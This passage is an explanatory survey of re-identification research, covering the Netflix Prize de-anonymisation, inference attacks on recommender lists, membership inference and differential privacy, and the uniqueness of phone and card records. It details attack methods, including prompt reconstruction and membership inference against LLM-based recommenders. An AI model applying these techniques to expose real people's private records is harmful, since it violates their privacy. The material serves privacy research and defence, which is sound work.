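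The algorithm then divides the best record's lead over the second-best by the standard deviation of all the scores in the file. Narayanan and Shmatikov call the result the eccentricity, and their algorithm accepts a match only if the eccentricity is at least 1.5. If the standard deviation is 0.06, A's lead of 0.31 is 5.2 standard deviations, and the algorithm accepts A. If Netflix had not published the target's record, B would come first, but its lead over C would be only 1.2 standard deviations, and the algorithm would return no match.

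The weights are a rule of thumb. In the example, the obscure film counts two and a half times as much as the blockbuster. The difference would be larger in bits, since a film that 100 of the 480,189 subscribers rated supplies 12.2 bits and one that 100,000 rated supplies 2.3. The flatter weights use less of the information in rare films, but they also reduce the harm from an attacker's mistake about one. Narayanan and Shmatikov chose the constants 1.5 and 30 days because they gave the best results on this file. That would normally make the results look better than they should, but they point out that a real attacker would tune the method too, which requires only the published file.

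### The sparsity theorem

Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried to prove that very few facts about someone are enough to find them in any sparse dataset. Their proof covers a simpler algorithm, which rejects a record if any known rating fails to match.

"Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets" defines the similarity of two records as the number of entries on which they agree, divided by the number of films that appear in at least one of them. If two subscribers have rated 200 films each, have 100 in common and agree on all of those, their similarity is 100/300, or one third. A file is sparse if few of its records are similar to any other. For the vast majority of subscribers in the Netflix file, no other record had a similarity above 0.5, even when the comparison ignored stars and dates and used only which films people had rated.

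Take a file of *N* records and a target who has no neighbour with a similarity above 1 − ε − δ. According to the theorem, an attacker can single out the target's record with probability at least 1 − ε if he knows

m ≥ log(N/ε) / log(1/(1 − δ))

entries chosen at random from it, each correct to within a small tolerance.

The proof bounds the chance that another record matches the known films by coincidence. Since no other record is a close neighbour, each one should agree with the target on less than a fraction 1 − δ of the target's films. The chance that it agrees on all *m* known films is therefore less than (1 − δ)<sup>m</sup>. There are fewer than *N* other records, so the chance that any of them matches on all *m* is at most *N*(1 − δ)<sup>m</sup>. Setting this equal to ε and solving for *m* gives the formula.

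One step of the proof has a gap. Because similarity is calculated over every film in either record, a subscriber who has rated 3,000 films could match all 50 of a target's ratings and still have a similarity below 0.02. The Netflix file contains thousands of people with more than a thousand ratings. The proof works if similarity is instead defined as the share of the target's entries that the other record matches. The difference may not matter much in practice, because even someone who has rated a great many films will seldom match a stranger's stars and dates as well as the titles.

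The formula requires 27 known ratings when *N* = 480,189, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.45, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.5. It requires this many because the proof allows every other subscriber to agree with the target on up to 55% of the target's films. If no other subscriber agreed on more than 10%, the formula would require only seven.

The size of the file matters much less than how sparse it is. A file of everyone alive, about 8.3 billion people, would raise the number of ratings required from 27 to 44 if it were equally sparse. The assumption that the attacker knows a random selection of the target's films is more questionable, because the films people mention to colleagues are more likely to be widely seen ones.

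### Simulated attackers

To find out how many films an attacker needs in practice, Narayanan and Shmatikov picked random records, copied a few ratings from each, added errors and ran the algorithm to find the original. They knew which record each set of ratings came from, so they could check whether the algorithm was right.

| What the attacker knows | Share of records found |
|---|---|
| Eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with dates within 14 days | 99% |
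| Two ratings, with dates within 3 days | 68% |
| Eight films, six of them correct and outside the 500 most-rated, with no dates | 84% |

For the 32% of subscribers whom two ratings did not single out, the attacker needed about 3 more bits of information, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely candidates. With no prior knowledge, he would have needed 19 bits. Also knowing roughly how many films the target had rated, even with a 50% error, more than doubled the chance of success in some of the simulations.

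Two ratings reveal so much mainly because of their dates. A date known to within three days leaves a window of seven days out of about 2,190. If people had rated films at an even pace over the six years, each date would supply 8.3 bits, so two would supply 16.6 of the 19 needed, even without the titles. Ratings cluster in busy periods, so the dates actually supply less, but that is still a lot of information from something few people would consider identifying.

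An attacker would seldom know these dates so well, because the file records when someone entered a rating, not when they watched the film. Subscribers may rate a film months after seeing it, or rate fifty old films in one evening when they join. The 68% is therefore better understood as a measure of how distinctive the records are than as an attacker's likely success rate. The 84% doesn't depend on dates. It does depend on less popular films, but 90% of subscribers had rated at least five films outside the 500 most-rated, and 80% had rated at least ten.

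### Targets who are not in the file

Seven out of eight subscribers were not in the published file, and a search for one of them could return a stranger who matched by chance. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested for this by running each search with the target's record in the file and then without it. They report that, when the attacker knew enough, the algorithm had a high probability of finding the record when it was there and returning no match when it was not.

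Precision depends heavily on the exact rate of false alarms. Suppose one target in eight is in the file, and the algorithm finds 90% of those who are. Precision is 93% if the algorithm names a stranger for 1% of the absent targets, but 72% if it does so for 5% of them. Both figures assume that the attacker knows the target subscribes to Netflix.

Narayanan and Shmatikov also prove that a sparse sample is evidence of a sparse full dataset, so a subscriber missing from the file is unlikely to have a near-double in it. The guarantee is weak. If 30% of all subscribers had exactly one near-double, a random sample of one in eight would contain the double for fewer than 4% of the people in it, so the sample would look sparse. They acknowledge that the bound is pessimistic and consider such a dataset extremely unlikely. They are probably right, since people with common tastes tend to resemble many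 other subscribers, and a sample would include some of them.

The removal test is stronger evidence because it measures false alarms directly. If Netflix chose its sample at random, as it claimed, the subscribers it left out should be much like those whose records the researchers removed. But the number of subscribers with a given number of ratings changes abruptly at around 20, and Narayanan and Shmatikov suspect that Netflix drew only from people with more than 20 ratings. If so, the subscribers it left out included many who had rated only a few popular films, and false alarms could be more common among them than in the test.

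### Two matches on IMDb

In the simulations, the attacker's knowledge came from the Netflix file. To test the attack with outside information, Narayanan and Shmatikov used the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), a website where people rate films publicly, often under their real names. IMDb's terms of service restrict automated collection, so they looked at only about 50 users.

The IMDb data was much messier than the data in the simulations. Many films were not available on Netflix, and some users had written a comment without giving a score. Some people rated a film on both sites at the same time, but for others the two dates might not match at all. But the algorithm could use every film a person had rated on IMDb instead of just eight.

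Two users had a strong match. For one, the best-matching record scored about 28 standard deviations above the second-best, mainly because of the star ratings. For the other, the gap was about 15 standard deviations, mainly because of the dates. For nearly all the other users, it was no more than 2.

Both strong matches are probably correct, but a result 28 standard deviations out is weaker evidence than it would be if the scores followed a bell curve, which would make such a result practically impossible by chance. Most of the half-million records fit a given person's films badly and a few fit fairly well, so large leads are more common than a bell curve would suggest. The other 48 users provide a more informative comparison. Most of them probably had no record in the file, so their results indicate how far ahead a wrong record usually gets, and the two strong matches were many times further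 ahead. A long series of matching dates is also hard to explain by coincidence.

Still, nobody confirmed the matches. Narayanan and Shmatikov write in their abstract that they "successfully identified" the records of known users, but acknowledge later in the paper that they have no independent way to tell whether a record belongs to the user. Sweeney's matches in Washington State had better support because some of the patients confirmed theirs.

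The test also does not measure how many IMDb users an attacker could find. The algorithm matched two of the 50 users, or 4%, but only about six would have been in the published file even if all 50 had been Netflix subscribers. The number who subscribed is unknown, so the algorithm may have found everyone who was in the file or missed most of them. Even if the 50 had been a random sample of IMDb users, two matches would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 0.5% and 14%. Narayanan and Shmatikov call the test a proof of concept and say that it implies nothing about the percentage of IMDb users who can be identified. The two matches do make it likely that some people's public ratings are enough to expose ratings they kept private.

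### From a list of films to a person's views

In the preprint, Narayanan and Shmatikov list what they learned about one of the two users from films he had rated on Netflix but not on IMDb. They write that they could immediately tell his political orientation from his strong opinions on *Fahrenheit 9/11* and a documentary about Noam Chomsky, and they guess at his religion from two films about Jesus. They note that he gave one star to both items with gay themes, and wonder whether his dislike of *Super Size Me*, a documentary about eating fast food, implies something about his physical size.

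The published version is more careful. It drops the remark about his size, says his political orientation "may be revealed", and warns against drawing conclusions about people from their film preferences alone. This was a sensible change, because the record linkage and the attribute inference can go wrong separately. Even if the record is his, a low rating for a film with a gay theme may mean only that he thought it was a bad film. The ratings also may not be his, because families share accounts. In a comment under Lohr (2010), *Netflix Cancels Contest Plans and Settles Suit*, one subscriber pointed out that his son watched a lot on his account whenever he came home.

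But the ratings can be sensitive even without any such inference. Some people would not want their colleagues to know that they had watched a particular film. Narayanan and Shmatikov add that the harm could last, because once someone has linked a subscriber's name to her Netflix record, she can no longer discuss the same films under a new pseudonym without risking that somebody will connect the pseudonym to her.

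### The second contest and the lawsuit

Narayanan and Shmatikov released a first draft of their study two weeks after Netflix published the ratings. They recall in *An open letter to Netflix from the authors of the de-anonymization paper* (2010) that the company dismissed their claims as "absolutely without merit". The contest continued for almost three more years. On 6 August 2009, shortly before awarding the prize, Netflix announced a second contest.

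This time the company planned to release more than 100 million entries that included subscribers' ages, sexes and ZIP codes, according to Techdirt's *Netflix $1 Million Award Shows The Value Of Collaboration*. The law professor Paul Ohm urged Netflix to cancel. In *Netflix's Impending (But Still Avoidable) Multi-Million Dollar Privacy Blunder*, published by CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton, he argued that age, sex and ZIP code would narrow the possibilities to a few hundred residents at most for many people.

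Ohm's figure understates the risk when an attacker knows that the target is a subscriber. Netflix had four million subscribers at the end of 2005, an average of about 120 per ZIP code. With two sexes and about sixty adult ages, that is roughly one subscriber for each combination of ZIP code, sex and age. A single film might then have been enough to find the right record or rule out a wrong one.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against deceptive business practices, contacted Netflix in October. Its staff worried that people could re-identify customers in the new data and that the release might contradict what Netflix had told customers about sharing their information.

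On 17 December, subscribers filed a class action, *Doe v. Netflix*, in federal court in California over the data from the first contest. Proskauer's *Netflix sued for largest voluntary privacy breach to date* (2009) reports that they accused the company of "the largest voluntary privacy breach to date". The lead plaintiff was an anonymous lesbian mother. According to Courthouse News Service's *Class Accuses Netflix of Willful Data Breach*, the plaintiffs feared a "Brokeback Mountain Factor", in which their viewing habits could reveal their sexual orientation or religion. The Advocate (2009) reported that they wanted more than $2,500 for each of over two million customers. That would come to more than $5 billion, although the published file covered only 480,189 people.

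The suit relied partly on the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which restricts the disclosure of personally identifiable rental records. Narayanan and Shmatikov had already asked whether that law covers a file from which someone can work out the names, but left the question to lawyers. No court answered it in this case, because Netflix settled the suit and cancelled the second contest on 12 March 2010. Lohr quotes Neil Hunt, Netflix's chief product officer, as saying that the settlement and an understanding with the FTC set "certain parameters" for how the company could use its data in future research.

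The FTC closed its inquiry the same day. According to the closing letter by Mithal (2010), an associate director at the agency, Netflix had promised not to release a second dataset publicly. If it shared one at all, it would do so only with researchers who accepted contractual limits on its use, and it would take measures against re-identification and talk to the FTC first. The letter states that closing the inquiry does not rule out a violation. It also places the research after the end of the first contest, which makes Netflix look less well informed than it was, since the company had known of the attack for almost three years when it announced the second contest.

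### Alternatives to publishing the file

K-anonymity would not have helped much, since any film could be a quasi-identifier. Another researcher, Matthew Wright, suggested publishing the ratings without the film titles. Contestants could still have looked for patterns, although nobody knew how much worse their predictions would be. Narayanan and Shmatikov thought removing the titles would make their attack harder but not impossible. Popularity and rating dates might well be enough to identify at least the best-known films.

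In their open letter, they recommended letting researchers run analyses on a system that Netflix controlled, with differential privacy to limit what the results could reveal about any one subscriber. Mironov and McSherry, in *Differentially Private Recommender Systems*, had already adapted leading algorithms from the Netflix Prize to use differential privacy.

Dan Kaminsky, a computer security researcher, replied in the comments that Netflix had no reason to take part, because it wanted better predictions and could get them by hiring a few teams under contract, without the bad press. He also argued that people would extract the data from an online system one query at a time. That would be a serious problem for a system that gave exact answers. Differential privacy is meant to prevent it by limiting how much anyone can learn in total, but it makes the results less accurate. Kaminsky was more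 convincing about the company's incentives, and Netflix promised the FTC something close to what he described, with access for a few approved researchers who had signed a contract.

### Narayanan and Shmatikov's view in 2019

Narayanan and Shmatikov returned to the subject in 2019, when their paper won an award for its lasting influence. By then, researchers had applied similar ideas to social networks, location data, credit card records, browsing histories and writing style. In 2026, Lermen and colleagues compared language models with older methods of this kind. Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that organisations which publish supposedly anonymous data should have to show that nobody can link it to individuals, instead of leaving critics to show that somebody can. This requirement would come close to banning the release of a file like Netflix's, because no company can know what its customers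 have said about films elsewhere or will say in the future.

They do see some use in removing names inside a company, because it makes employees less tempted to look up people they know. But they warn that the word "anonymized" makes customers feel safer than they are, and that better methods can also give false reassurance if a company applies them badly. Their example is Apple's use of differential privacy. The strength of the protection depends on a number called epsilon, and the risk grows in proportion to *e* raised to that number. Researchers usually consider a value of about 1 acceptable, but one analysis found that Apple allowed 16 per day. The risk would then be *e*<sup>15</sup>, or about 3.3 million, times as high as with a value of 1.

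They also observe that most companies that combine data about people don't need an algorithm like theirs. These companies match customers by hashed email addresses or phone numbers, which are codes computed from the originals. Two companies that use the same formula get the same code for the same address, so they can link their records without comparing films.

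## Amazon, Hunch, LibraryThing and Last.fm: reading private choices from recommendation lists

Netflix could have prevented the attack on its subscribers by not releasing the ratings file. But many sites that never release customer records still publish information calculated from them, such as Amazon's lists of what buyers of an item "also bought". In 2011, Calandrino and colleagues, including Narayanan and Shmatikov, showed that changes in such lists can reveal what a particular customer has just bought.

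### Three known books

The attacker starts with a few items that he knows the target owns, perhaps because she reviewed them under her own name. He regularly saves the recommendation lists for those items and looks for a new item that appears or moves up in several of the lists at the same time.

Suppose Nora has reviewed three books on a shop's website and now buys a guide to divorce, which had 99 buyers before her. The shop scores the similarity of two books by dividing the number of customers who bought both by the square root of the product of the two books' buyer counts. Amazon's engineers once described using this formula, called the cosine measure.

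| Book Nora has reviewed | Buyers | Of these, buyers of the divorce guide | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beekeeping manual | 36 | 1, then 2 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| History of Finnish architecture | 64 | 0, then 1 | 0 | 0.013 |
| Bestselling novel | 10,000 | 30, then 31 | 0.030 | 0.031 |

Her purchase doubles the guide's similarity to the beekeeping manual and links it to the architecture book for the first time, but hardly changes its similarity to the novel. The attack therefore gives more weight to the lists of obscure items.

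Another customer who owned both obscure books could have caused the same changes. If the shop has a million customers who choose their books independently, the expected number who own both is 36 × 64 / 1,000,000, or about 0.002, so Nora is probably the only one. Three beekeeping manuals would be weaker evidence, because many beekeepers might own all three. Two strangers who each own one of the obscure books could also have bought the guide on the same day, so the attacker wants as many lists as possible.

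The score also rises if somebody who already owns the divorce guide buys the beekeeping manual. Amazon's public sales ranks help tell these cases apart, since the item bought today usually rises slightly in rank.

### Inference and prediction

A recommender predicts Nora's interest in the divorce guide from what similar customers have bought, and its estimate barely changes between the day before she buys it and the day after. The attack uses changes in the recommendation lists between those two days, so it can date the purchase approximately and detect one that nobody would have predicted. When Calandrino and colleagues tried it on Netflix data, at least half of the films it correctly inferred were outside a predictor's top 1,000 suggestions for that person.

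### Hunch

Hunch, a recommendation site, asked its users multiple-choice questions about themselves. It did not publish their individual answers, but anyone could download the covariance between every pair of answers. This covariance tends to rise when one person chooses both answers. Hunch was the easiest of the four sites to attack because these numbers were exact.

Five volunteers each answered 20 questions. The researchers gave their algorithm 15 of each volunteer's answers and had it infer the other five, 25 secret answers in all. They report that the algorithm, when tuned to avoid mistakes, inferred a third of its test users' secret answers without error. For the volunteers, that would be about eight answers, too few to establish that errors are rare. The test also assumed that an attacker could choose the questions and get the target to answer them all at about the same time.

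The researchers then created nine simulated users and lost the data for one. Each of the remaining eight had 30 known answers and 10 secret ones. The algorithm got 59 of the 80 secret answers right (73.75%). A statistical predictor that used the same known answers and Hunch's published numbers got 27 right (33.75%).

This comparison puts the predictor at a disadvantage. The researchers chose each simulated answer at random, in proportion to how many real users had given it, so the known answers gave no clue to the secret ones, whereas a real person's politics and hometown might help predict their other answers. But the 59 correct answers show that the algorithm was detecting what the simulated users had entered, since it had no pattern of tastes to rely on.

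### LibraryThing and Last.fm

LibraryThing, where over a million members catalogued their books, published only lists of 10 to 30 related books and updated them daily. Calandrino and colleagues followed three very active members for four months, using 200 books from each member's collection as the known items. The algorithm made 58 inferences per user with 50% accuracy at a looser setting, or 6 per user with 90% accuracy at a stricter one. These members added 30 to 40 books a month. If the inferences cover all four months, the algorithm found about a fifth of the new books at the looser setting and about 4% at the stricter one.

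Many of the mistakes came from public libraries, which had accounts with thousands of books. If a library already had all the target's known books in its account, adding a new one could change the recommendation lists in the same way as if the target had added it.

The results for the music service Last.fm were weak. The researchers knew the 500 most-played tracks of each of nine listeners, but Last.fm updated its lists only once during the six-month experiment. That update came after about four months, and Last.fm changed its recommendation method at the same time. Each listener's effect on the lists was also mixed with that of millions of others. For one of the nine, 557 of 2,612 guesses were correct (21%). A stricter setting left ten guesses for the same person, seven of them correct. For another listener, one setting produced 31 correct guesses, but these were only 34% of the guesses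 made.

### Amazon and the Netflix simulation

The researchers had no Amazon purchase records to check their inferences against. They monitored the lists of the top ten related items for everything that 539 active reviewers had reviewed, and in a month their algorithm produced 290,182 inferences about who had bought what. Only 787 of these had support from at least five of the lists.

They describe three inferences that the customer later seemed to confirm by reviewing the item. One customer, called Mr. Smith, had reviewed many gay-themed books and films. Another gay-themed film appeared in the recommendation lists for five items he had reviewed, and its sales rank improved from just under 50,000 to under 20,000. He reviewed it within a month. The timing is suggestive, but all three customers bought something similar to what they had reviewed before, so a good predictor might have suggested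 the same items. The three successes were also chosen after the fact, so they don't show how many of the other inferences were wrong.

To measure errors on a larger scale, the researchers built their own recommender from the Netflix Prize ratings. They took random samples of 10,000 subscribers, assumed that half of each person's ratings were public, and attacked the roughly 1,570 people who had at least 100 public ratings. These people together made about 1,510 ratings in the month under attack. When 90% of its guesses were correct, the algorithm inferred 4.5% of those ratings, or about 68, which is one for every 23 people. When it made as many guesses as there were ratings to find, 22% of the guesses were correct.

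These results are for a much smaller service than Netflix. The researchers used samples because, in the full file of about half a million people, most pairs of popular films had dozens of simultaneous ratings each day, which hid any one person's effect. When they announced the study, Calandrino and colleagues acknowledged that, outside Hunch, the attacks worked on only a small share of users, and that people on larger sites were much safer. They added that even one correct inference may do harm, for example by revealing a medical condition.

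### Fake accounts

An attacker can also manipulate a recommender that compares users. Suppose it bases each person's recommendations on the ten most similar users. The attacker creates ten fake accounts and fills each one with the items he knows are in the target's history. Each fake account's ten nearest neighbours should then be the other nine fakes and the target. If the site recommends an item that the attacker did not enter, that item must have come from the target's history.

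Calandrino and colleagues estimated that about eight known items would be enough on a site with hundreds of thousands of users, but they did not test this. Frey, Guerraoui and colleagues tested it in *Collaborative Filtering Under a Sybil Attack* (2015), using the ratings of 943 users of the film site MovieLens. Even when the attacker knew half of the target's ratings, fewer than half of the guesses were correct.

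Other real users had displaced the target from the fakes' neighbourhoods. All but 45 of the 943 people had at least one "perfectly similar" counterpart, because the software compared only films that both people had rated. Two people with one film in common counted as a perfect match, even if one gave it five stars and the other one. This formula ignores most of what makes a record distinctive, so the result is weak evidence against the claim that a few ratings single someone out, although Frey and colleagues regard it as contradicting that claim. They also found that attacks on many people at once interfered with each other, because one target's fakes became neighbours of another target's fakes.

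An attacker who watches recommendation lists can learn only about behaviour after the watching begins. *Exposing Private User Behaviors of Collaborative Filtering via Model Inversion Techniques* (Hidano, Murakami and colleagues, 2020) uses fake accounts to uncover earlier behaviour. The accounts rate items in a pattern that makes a matrix-factorisation system recommend a harmless "decoy" item to people who have a particular sensitive item in their history. If the target later mentions that the site recommended the decoy, the attacker infers that her history includes the sensitive item.

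They used check-ins from the location service Foursquare to test whether the attack could reveal that someone had visited a hospital. At best, precision was 100% and recall was 50%, compared with 74.6% and 23.5% on MovieLens. The attacker has to see some of the target's own recommendations, which are usually private, and know roughly how the system represents its items. Fake accounts can also be expensive if each has to buy something.

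### Was this person's data used?

Membership inference means working out whether a system learned from a particular person's data, or from a particular record. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021) made the first such attack on recommenders in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*. They compared the items a person had used with the items the system recommended to her. If the two sets were similar, the system had probably learned from her history. To decide how similar the sets had to be, they built their own copy of the recommender, so that they knew whose data it had learned from, and trained a classifier on it.

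The measure of success was the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This probability was 0.987 on a set of Amazon music purchases when the attacker knew the recommender's algorithm and had similar data. On Last.fm data, it fell from 0.929 to 0.827 when the attacker guessed the algorithm wrong.

These figures depend heavily on how the test treated non-members, who all received the most popular items. The attack therefore had to tell personalised lists from bestseller lists, which is fairly easy. In their survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the assumption that non-members get only the most popular items "brittle", because current systems can also personalise recommendations for people whose data they did not train on. When Zhang and colleagues recommended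 randomly selected popular items to non-members instead, their attack became at least 12% less effective, and over 40% less effective with one of the algorithms.

Learning that someone's data was used to train a recommender may reveal little more than that they use the service. Learning that the training data included a particular record, such as one purchase, is closer to what the 2011 attack reveals, but according to the survey the two are not the same. A shop may have sold someone a book without using that sale to train its recommender.

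### Slower lists and added noise

Calandrino and colleagues suggested several ways for sites to make their attack harder:

- They could publish shorter lists, because one purchase affects the bottom of a list more than the top.
- They could update rare items only a few times a year, so that many purchases take effect together. A sudden rise in an obscure book's popularity would then take months to appear.
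- They could leave out links between unrelated genres unless these are strong, at the cost of some surprising and useful suggestions.
- They could limit automated downloads, although the Hunch attack needed at most 2,500 queries a day per target and Hunch allowed 5,000.

None of these guarantees that a cleverer attack will fail. Differential privacy does give a guarantee, by limiting how much any one record can change what a site publishes. A randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible outputs,

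Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The small number δ allows for rare failures. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, nothing the site publishes can be more than 2.7 times as likely with Nora's purchase in the database as without it. An attacker who thought there was a 10% chance that she had bought the divorce guide could raise that estimate to at most 23%, whatever else he knew. The same inequality limits membership inference, so an attack that wrongly identifies 1% of non-members as members can detect at most 2.7% of members.

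The loss of accuracy is easiest to see in randomised response, in which each customer's own device adds the noise. If the device reports truthfully whether she bought a certain book with probability 3/4, and falsely otherwise, a buyer's device is three times as likely as a non-buyer's to report "yes", so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If 100 of 1,000 customers bought the book, the site will receive about 75 true and 225 false reports of a purchase. It can correct for the false reports on average, but its estimate of the number of buyers will typically be off by about 27. That error is tolerable for a book with 100 buyers, but it makes the estimate useless for a book with five. The noise hides the obscure purchases that the 2011 attack exploits, but a recommender cannot serve people with unusual tastes without data on those purchases.

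Each new release of the data also weakens the privacy guarantee. Under the simplest accounting, a hundred daily lists with an ε of 0.1 each add up to an ε of 10. A reader of Calandrino and colleagues' announcement suggested adding different random noise to every query, but an attacker could reduce that noise tenfold by averaging a hundred answers. Calandrino replied that he knew of no differentially private method that could handle the size and update frequency of a real recommender and still give good recommendations.

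Researchers have since concentrated on adding noise either during training or to each user's data beforehand. Parsarad and Wagner (2025), in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, compared both approaches on four types of recommender. A neural network with noise added during training did best, losing less than 10% of its accuracy at an ε of about 1. Two matrix-factorisation methods lost more, especially for users with niche preferences.

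A survey by He and colleagues cites much larger losses in performance. In one system that learned on users' own devices, noise made an attack up to 67% less effective but reduced recommendation accuracy by 65%. In another system, making the attack 40% less effective reduced performance by 90%. Results from different systems and measures are hard to compare, but these suggest that the small loss in Parsarad and Wagner's best case is not typical.

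Müllner and Schedl (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Targeted Differential Privacy*, tried to reduce the loss of recommendation accuracy by adding noise only to the data most typical of a particular gender or age group. They report that this leaks less than adding noise uniformly. However, the formal privacy guarantee covers only the data that receives noise, so an obscure purchase that reveals little about age or gender could remain exposed.

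### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer recommenders write a customer's history into a text prompt and use a language model to suggest items, and the prompt can leak. In *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to reconstruct the prompt from the probabilities the recommender assigned to each possible next word. From the more vulnerable of two recommenders, they recovered about 65% of the films in the prompts and 35% of the books. In the film test, they recovered both age and gender exactly in 87% of cases. From the other recommender, they recovered 51% of the films, and age and gender in 50% of cases.

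Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gap between films and books to their training data, which included 96% of the film titles in the test but only 83% of the book titles. Their attacker also needs the word probabilities, which ordinary customers never see, so they suppose that he intercepts them between the model and the shop.

Other systems put several customers' histories into the prompt as examples of good recommendations. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an outsider who can only ask for recommendations can tell if a person's history is among the examples. In one attack, the outsider submits the person's history and counts how many of her earlier recommendations come back. In another, the outsider replaces part of the history with unrelated items. If the recommendations hardly change,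 the model is probably copying from an example.

Both attacks worked well on open models from several companies. An adaptation of the older method, which compares a person's history with their recommendations, performed poorly. Asking the model whether it had seen someone with a particular history also worked, until the researchers told it not to answer such questions. Instructions and filters weakened the two main attacks in only some cases.

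The attacker must already know the target's history and some of her past recommendations, so he learns only that the shop used them. The tests had equal numbers of members and non-members, but a shop with a million customers might put only ten of them in a prompt. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would then produce about 10,000 false matches if the attacker tried everyone. An attacker interested in one person has better odds if the shop picks examples that resemble the customer making the request, because submitting the target's history may bring up her own record.

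Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attack Against Large Language Model-Based Recommendation Systems*, try to detect whose data was used to train a model, instead of whose data is in its prompt. They build their own model to imitate the recommender, and report better results than earlier methods that also used an imitation model.

Language models can also undo a protection that Matthew Wright proposed for the Netflix file, which was to publish the ratings without film titles. Many recommenders represent each item by an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes from the item's description. *Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) assumes that an attacker has obtained such embeddings without the titles. The attacker uses the same model to compute embeddings for a public catalogue, then looks for the closest match to each one obtained.

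They scored each item as 1 if the right title came first, 1/2 if it came second, and so on. When the original text included the title, an attacker who knew only a list of titles averaged 0.91 to 1.00 on films. Rewriting the descriptions without names reduced the average to between 0.06 and 0.17, but an attacker with his own plot summaries still averaged 0.32 to 0.51. The rewritten descriptions also made the recommendations worse. Beková and Alves found that, once an attacker had recovered the titles, he could again use a few known ratings to find a person's full record.

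### The 2011 attack today

These studies test different attacks, so they do not show whether the original one would still work. Hunch removed the feature that gave exact numbers soon after the experiment, for unrelated reasons, which ended the most successful version of the attack. On a very large shop, other customers' purchases would probably hide most of what one person does. The method does not depend on any technology that has since disappeared, and it remains plausible on a small site that updates long lists of related items every day, particularly against someone with an unusual combination of interests.

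The attack would not work on a recommender that suggests items only because their descriptions are similar, since a purchase does not change a description. It also would not work on a language model that answers each customer privately, unless the site also publishes lists based on what people buy. But customers sometimes share their recommendations on social media, and *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) describes how an analyst could use those lists to infer a person's demographic traits.

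## Phone and credit card records: how far uniqueness goes towards identification

A phone company's records show roughly where its customers were when their phones connected, and a bank's records show where its customers shopped. These records resemble the Netflix ratings in that almost no two are alike. In two studies, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, a researcher in computational privacy, and his colleagues measured how few entries would single out one person's record, without identifying anyone by name. Four were enough for 95% of people in a file of phone records and 90% in a file of card purchases.

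### Four places and times

The phone study, published in 2013, used 15 months of records from 2006 and 2007 covering about 1.5 million people in a small European country, according to The Journalist's Resource's summary, *Unique in the crowd*. The records gave each phone's position by antenna and by hour. The researchers drew a few of these points at random from one person's record and counted how many records in the file contained all of them. For 95% of people, four points matched only their own record.

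Two points were already enough to single out many people. *No silver bullet* (Narayanan and Felten, 2014) says that two random points are likely to be a person's home and workplace, and that other studies have found home and workplace pairs to be distinctive.

MIT Media Lab's *The Privacy Bounds of Human Mobility* concludes that even coarse datasets provide little anonymity. In the researchers' formula, uniqueness falls roughly as the tenth root of the resolution. If that held exactly, data ten times coarser would still leave 79% as many people unique, and data a hundred times coarser would leave 63%.

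The share can be lower than 95% in other datasets. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points single out nearly 75% of people in phone data from Shenzhen, and that further points raise the share only to about 80%.

A larger population should also make it more common for two people to share the same points. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021) estimates that four points, each accurate to about a square kilometre and an hour, would still single out 93% of 60 million people. Its lower bound for that share is 22%. The study compares this bound with the 5% re-identification risk that a United Nations data centre considers acceptable, but the comparison treats every unique record as an identified person.

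### Card purchases

*Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) used three months of card transactions by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The data came from an unnamed member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Each transaction listed the shop, day and price, with a code in place of the customer's name.

The paper's example is a man called Scott, who went to a bakery on 23 September and a restaurant on 24 September. If only one customer in the file made both purchases, an attacker who knows about them can read the rest of Scott's record, including what he spent. Four such purchases singled out 90% of customers. Knowing the approximate price as well raised uniqueness by 22% on average.

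The researchers then blurred the data. At one very coarse setting, an attacker knew each purchase only to within 15 days, a cluster of 350 neighbouring shops and a price band such as $5 to $16. Four purchases singled out fewer than 15% of customers at this setting, but ten singled out more than 80%.

Simple counting would have predicted a smaller loss. Clusters of 350 divide the 10,000 shops into about 29 areas, and three months contain six periods of 15 days. That makes about 170 combinations, or 7.4 bits per purchase even without the price. Four purchases should supply about 30 bits, far more than the 20 needed to pick one person out of 1.1 million. They supply much less because people keep shopping in the same few areas, so the second purchase is easy to guess from the first.

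Women were slightly easier to single out than men (93% against 89%), and people on high incomes were easier to single out than people on low ones (93% against 88%). The factor that best distinguished these groups was how people divided their time among shops.

Both studies took the attacker's known points from the dataset being attacked, so the points were always correct and the target was always present. A real attacker might misremember a date or look for someone who uses a different bank.

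### Unique in the file, unique in the country

*A new privacy debate* (2015), a set of letters in *Science*, contains the first objections. Barth-Jones, who had questioned the Weld case, and four colleagues pointed out that the card study had not linked any data to identities, although it used the word "reidentify" throughout. They also argued that a customer who is unique among 1.1 million may not be unique in the whole country, and that the file left out cash purchases and other banks' cards.

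Suppose an attacker knows a few facts that fit one person in five million by chance. In a file of 1.1 million people, the expected number of strangers who fit is 0.22, so the target has an 80% chance of being unique there. In a country of 20 million, the expected number is four, and the chance of being unique falls to 2%. If the attacker knows that the target is in the file and finds exactly one matching record, that record must be hers. If the attacker knows only that she lives in the country, the probability that the record is hers is only about 21%.

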